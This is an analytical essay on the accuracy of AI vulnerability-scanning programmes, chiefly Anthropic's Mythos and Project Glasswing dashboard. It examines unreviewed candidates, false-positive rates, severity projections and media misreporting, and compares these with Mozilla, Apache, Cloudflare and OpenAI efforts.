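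Filtering out false positives also costs money, because each check uses computing time. If 2% of candidates are real flaws and the filter keeps 80% of those, a system has to check about 63 candidates for each real flaw it delivers. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 cost 15 cents per warning, and at that rate 63 checks cost about $9. Searching can cost far more than filtering. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the most critical flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

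## Large scanning programmes and their unchecked candidates

Even with automatic checks, a large search can produce more candidates than people have time to review. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that its Claude models had produced 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 valid, or 94.2%. The other 31,590, about five sixths of the total, have no published error rate.

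The candidates come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. It runs these alongside Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search their own code. The April launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" but didn't give the number of candidates the model had produced or how many had turned out to be wrong. Anthropic opened the dashboard six weeks later.

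### Two routes to the maintainers

| Stage | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Candidates reach maintainers by two routes. In the first, one of six outside firms reproduces and triages the finding, then writes a report. In the other, Anthropic sends the finding straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for everything unscreened. These direct reports make up 63% of the total and, according to the dashboard, may contain false positives.

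Maintainers have therefore received 31% of the valid findings (1,862 of 6,009), not the 85% obtained by dividing 5,087 by 6,009. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of known problems, but Anthropic says it also has many confirmed bugs that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

The last two rows combine both routes. Maintainers have patched 12% of the reported flaws, but the dashboard doesn't show how many of those patches followed an outside review. Separate figures would give a rough idea of whether the unreviewed reports are worse, and by how much.

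### What the 94.2% covers

The firms rejected 367 of the findings they reviewed and accepted 94.2%. The accepted findings include duplicates and "won't fix" findings. The latter are real bugs that the maintainers probably won't repair, perhaps because attackers can't normally reach the code or the project never promised to resist that kind of attack. curl's maintainers would call many of these ordinary bugs. The 94.2% figure is therefore closer to the share of real defects than to the share of confirmed vulnerabilities.

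Anthropic counts this way because the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see a report, when nobody knows yet which flaws the maintainers will choose to fix. Anthropic also acknowledges that a firm can get a verdict wrong. It recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

On 26 August the dashboard listed 5,008 reviewed findings, of which 4,576 (91.4%) were valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November the firms had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number of valid findings had grown by 1,433. The number reviewed but not accepted fell from 432 to 367, which new reviews alone can't explain. Perhaps the firms reversed some rejections, or perhaps the August total of reviewed findings included some that didn't yet have a verdict. Anthropic explains why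 three other totals fell in November but doesn't mention this one. Without an explanation, the rise to 94.2% is poor evidence that the models have become more accurate.

### How many of all the candidates could be valid

For all 37,966 candidates, the published counts give only a lower and an upper limit. If every unreviewed candidate is false, the valid share is

6,009 / 37,966 = 16%

If every unreviewed candidate is true, it is

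(37,966 − 367) / 37,966 = 99%

Neither extreme is believable, but the dashboard's figures alone can't narrow the range. The next table repeats the calculation for two earlier dates. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* (2026), and the August candidate total comes from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

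| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Not reviewed | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 |
| Possible valid share of all candidates | 7% to 99% | 17% to 98% | 16% to 99% |

Between May and August the firms reviewed almost exactly as many candidates as the models added. After that the models added 11,813 and the firms reviewed 1,368, about 20 a day. At that pace the firms would need more than four years to review the remaining candidates, even if the models stopped producing new ones.

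Reviewing a random sample would narrow the range with far less work. Suppose the firms picked 400 of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates at random and judged 300 of them valid. The valid share of all 37,966 would then almost certainly lie between about 75% and 82%. Those 400 reviews would be about 6% of the number the firms have already done. BugStone's developers used a sample of the same size for their kernel findings.

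The 6,376 reviewed candidates aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes those that look most severe. As of May, Mythos had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 (28%) of those, but only about 150 (about 1%) of the 16,817 rated medium or low. A rate based mainly on severe findings is weak evidence about the rest. Severe findings might be easier to confirm, since many are memory errors that reproducibly crash a program, or they might be wrong more often because the model exaggerates.

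Echo, a software supply chain company, raised a related doubt in Help Net Security's article. It suspected that the reviewed candidates were the best ones, in which case May's 90.8% would be a poor guide to the others. The August figures are a partial test of this. If the firms had started with the most convincing candidates and worked down, their acceptance rate should have dropped, but they accepted 2,850 of the next 3,108, or 91.7%. That is reassuring about the kind of finding the firms choose to review, though new candidates kept arriving and may have replaced the best of the old ones.

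There is a good argument for reviewing severe findings first, because fixing them protects more people. But Anthropic could also reserve one review in twenty for a candidate chosen at random. If it had done so from the start, it would now have a random sample of about 320, enough to estimate the share of candidates that are valid to within five or six percentage points.

### The projection of 3,900 serious flaws

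In May, Anthropic's progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that reviewers had assessed 1,752 severe candidates. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid, but agreed that only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 severe candidates, including those not yet reviewed, and concluded that Mythos was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

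The arithmetic is right, and Anthropic stated that it was using the current rate. But the result depends on reviewers confirming the remaining 4,450 candidates at the same rate as the 1,752 they had already assessed.

| Share of the other 4,450 confirmed as serious | Total serious flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 1,094 |
| 31.2%, half the observed rate | About 2,480 |
| 62.4%, the observed rate | About 3,870 |
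| All | 5,544 |

The acceptance rate stayed steady through August, which makes a result near the third row more plausible than it was in May. This isn't a full test, because the later totals include valid findings of every severity and don't show how many were serious.

The November dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the outside firms. Of the 1,430 findings in the comparison that Claude rated high or critical, the firms gave 96% one of those two ratings. In May they had done so for only 69% of the valid ones. Applying the 96% to unreviewed candidates would give a much higher projection, but it would be a mistake, because the comparison covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic reports serious findings first, so those that the firms downgraded were more likely to be left out.

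Maintainers also tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does. Among the flaws for which the ledger gave both ratings in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. In one case, Mythos reported a flaw as critical in Temporal Server, a program for running long automated tasks. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. If the May projection had used maintainers' ratings, it would probably have been well below 3,900.

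### How candidates became discoveries in the news

Anthropic's update described 6,202 flaws that Mythos "estimates" are high or critical, but many readers saw the number without that qualification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reported that 6,202 of the issues "were" high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reported that the model had detected more than 23,000 vulnerabilities. It also stated that 90.6% of the reviewed severe findings deserved their severity rating, but the correct figure was 62.4%.

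SecurityWeek's *Anthropic: Mythos Detected 23,000 Potential Vulnerabilities Across 1,000 OSS Projects* correctly included the word "potential" in its headline. But the article also said Anthropic believed the number of severe flaws might reach 6,200 as scanning continued. Mythos had already produced the 6,202 candidates behind that figure, and the total would be that high only if reviewers confirmed every one.

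Other articles mixed up what the numbers counted. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026) presented 1,726 valid findings as part of the 6,202 severe candidates, although the 1,726 covered every severity. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) described the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had reported in their own software as CVEs in the 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic had scanned separately. At the time, Anthropic's dashboard showed 88 published advisories for its open-source findings, 27 of them with CVE identifiers.

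Help Net Security's article on unchecked bugs also changes the number of projects, saying that Mythos scanned 281. That number probably comes from the May dashboard, quoted on a security mailing list by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which lists 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities across 281 projects. Those are the projects that had received reports, while Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000. Dividing the 23,019 candidates by 281 gives 82 per project, but the true average was at most 23.

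In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described 5,276 entries in Anthropic's ledger as validated, unique vulnerabilities. That figure includes every entry not marked as a duplicate or withdrawn. More than 3,000 of these entries are direct reports that no outside firm had reviewed.

Anthropic's own wording makes these mistakes easy. Its dashboard defines a candidate as a crash or hypothesis that nobody has triaged, but also refers to the "total number of vulnerabilities" that the models have found. Anthropic writes there that it has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities", which includes the 3,225 unreviewed reports. EconoTimes avoided the problem by putting both the number of candidates and the number judged valid in its headline.

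### The critics and Anthropic's answers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" in the May update, that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also called the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true". One of his readers replied that he couldn't know that without the data he said was missing.

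The low number of patches is weak evidence of false reports, because overloaded maintainers would also leave genuine reports unpatched. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic estimated it had disclosed. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent, that some projects fix flaws without an advisory, and that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Recency has become a less convincing explanation since then, though many reports on the November dashboard are also recent.

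Help Net Security's headline, that most of the bugs had never been checked by a human, is slightly too strong. The article itself says that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 candidates. By then, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 unvetted findings, and they had probably examined some. The basic complaint is still correct, and Anthropic doesn't dispute it. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. The service, OSS Scanner, leaves the checking to maintainers who sign up.

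In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixed entries, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals in the ledger. He questioned how the true positive rate could have risen to 94.2% with so many duplicates and withdrawals.

Most of the duplicates probably never entered the 94.2% rate. By early October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to EconoTimes. After the November correction for duplicates, the dashboard counted 3,225. The drop is close to the number of duplicates, which suggests that most of them were direct reports that the outside firms hadn't reviewed. That makes the 94.2% more credible, but it also means maintainers may have received more than 1,500 redundant reports.

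Garrity also took the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but the duplicates don't support that. Anthropic marks a ledger entry "duplicate" when it describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and "withdrawn" when it repeats an issue that was already known. His general concern is still reasonable, since in September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

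Garrity's count of 217 fixes is also far below the 629 patches on the dashboard. In September the two figures were 202 and 421. Garrity suspected poor quality control, but the ledger may instead not list a flaw as "fixed" until its details become public. In either case, one figure alone gives a misleading picture of Anthropic's own records.

Anthropic's ledger is its best answer to demands for evidence. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short string calculated from a document that describes the flaw, rates its severity and gives steps to reproduce it. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but any change to the document would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Anthropic never deletes hashes, so outsiders can also count how many findings it withdraws.

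A hash shows that Anthropic had written a finding down by the time the hash appeared and hasn't altered it since, but not that the finding is true. The ledger also covers only 7,349 findings. The other 30,617 candidates have no entry, so outsiders can't check the headline total.

Until now, Anthropic has given maintainers up to 90 days before it publishes a flaw, with exceptions. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) reports that by June, ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without becoming public. For reports sent from January 2027, the limit falls to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic is also giving maintainers 30 days' notice before it publishes severe flaws that are already overdue.

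The new limits don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those. So the findings whose accuracy is least certain may also stay secret longest. But secrecy doesn't explain the missing error rate for the unreviewed candidates, because Anthropic could publish the result of a random sample without revealing where any of the flaws are.

### Other large programmes

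Anthropic publishes more about its failures than most organisations making similar claims. The table compares its scans with Mozilla's work on Firefox, OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, and the accounts in Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) and OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*.

| Search | Findings announced | Candidates | Information about errors | Who judged |
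|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans | 6,009 | 37,966 | 367 of 6,376 reviewed | Outside firms |
| Cloudflare's own code | 2,000 | Not given | "Better than human testers" | Cloudflare |
| Firefox 150 | 271 | Not given | Fewer than 15 false positives | Mozilla |
| Apache projects | Not given | Not given | "Low levels of false positives" | Apache's security staff, then each project |
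| OpenAI's Codex Security | 11,353 | Not given | Down by more than half | Not given |
| OpenAI's kernel search | 948 | 2,308 | 584 not reproduced | Mostly other AI agents |

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, scanned more than fifty of its own code repositories with Mythos. Anthropic's May update includes the total of 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and the Cloudflare team's comparison of Mythos's error rate with that of human testers. Neither company gives either rate. Cloudflare set up its search to over-report, then had other agents try to disprove each finding, merge duplicates and check whether an attacker could reach the flaw. It is unclear whether the comparison uses Mythos's error rate from before or after those steps. Cloudflare also found more false positives in languages such as C and C++, so its rate might not apply to a company with a different mix of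 languages.

Mozilla's 271 is the strongest of these totals, because Firefox's developers accepted and fixed every flaw it counts. They rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Counting CVEs would greatly understate the total, because Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself under shared identifiers. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs, including some that Mozilla had found by other means. Google has access to Mythos, but SecurityWeek couldn't establish whether a recent surge in flaws found in Chrome came from Mythos, Google's own tools or both.

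The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 repositories in three days in August 2026. It reported low levels of false positives while still sending the findings to the projects that would assess them. Its preparation may matter more than this result. Volunteers from 75 projects first described which parts of their software they trust, which attacks they try to resist and which attacks they consider out of scope. Apache's security staff checked each description before the scan, so the tool could leave out findings that fell outside it. This addresses the weakness that curl's maintainers found in Anthropic's scanner and cut the cost of scanning by about a fifth.

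OpenAI announced in March 2026 that Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, had identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days. It added that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50%. That could mean a drop from 90% to 45% or from 10% to 5%, which would leave reviewers with very different numbers of false findings. OpenAI also said that critical issues appeared in fewer than 0.1% of the 1.2 million code changes scanned, and took this as a sign of little noise. But that figure only shows that the tool seldom rates anything critical, and it would be the same if all 792 critical findings were false.

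The Glasswing partners' combined total is larger than any in the table. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the figure comes from 33 organisations. Each presumably decided for itself what counted as verified, so the total may combine several definitions. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Glasswing was expanding to about 200 organisations, six times as many as supplied data, so one could reach that estimate by assuming that the others found nearly as much per organisation. However, organisations with impressive results may well have been more willing to supply data.

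OpenAI's kernel search is the only other entry in the table with a published number of candidates. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, called its 948 results "potential issues", which understates them, since OpenAI had working demonstrations. He also reported that OpenAI had found 81 "novel" vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla had already fixed hundreds of Firefox's flaws by the time OpenAI announced its 81, so comparing that number with Mythos's 271 doesn't show that Mythos is more than three times as good at searching Firefox.
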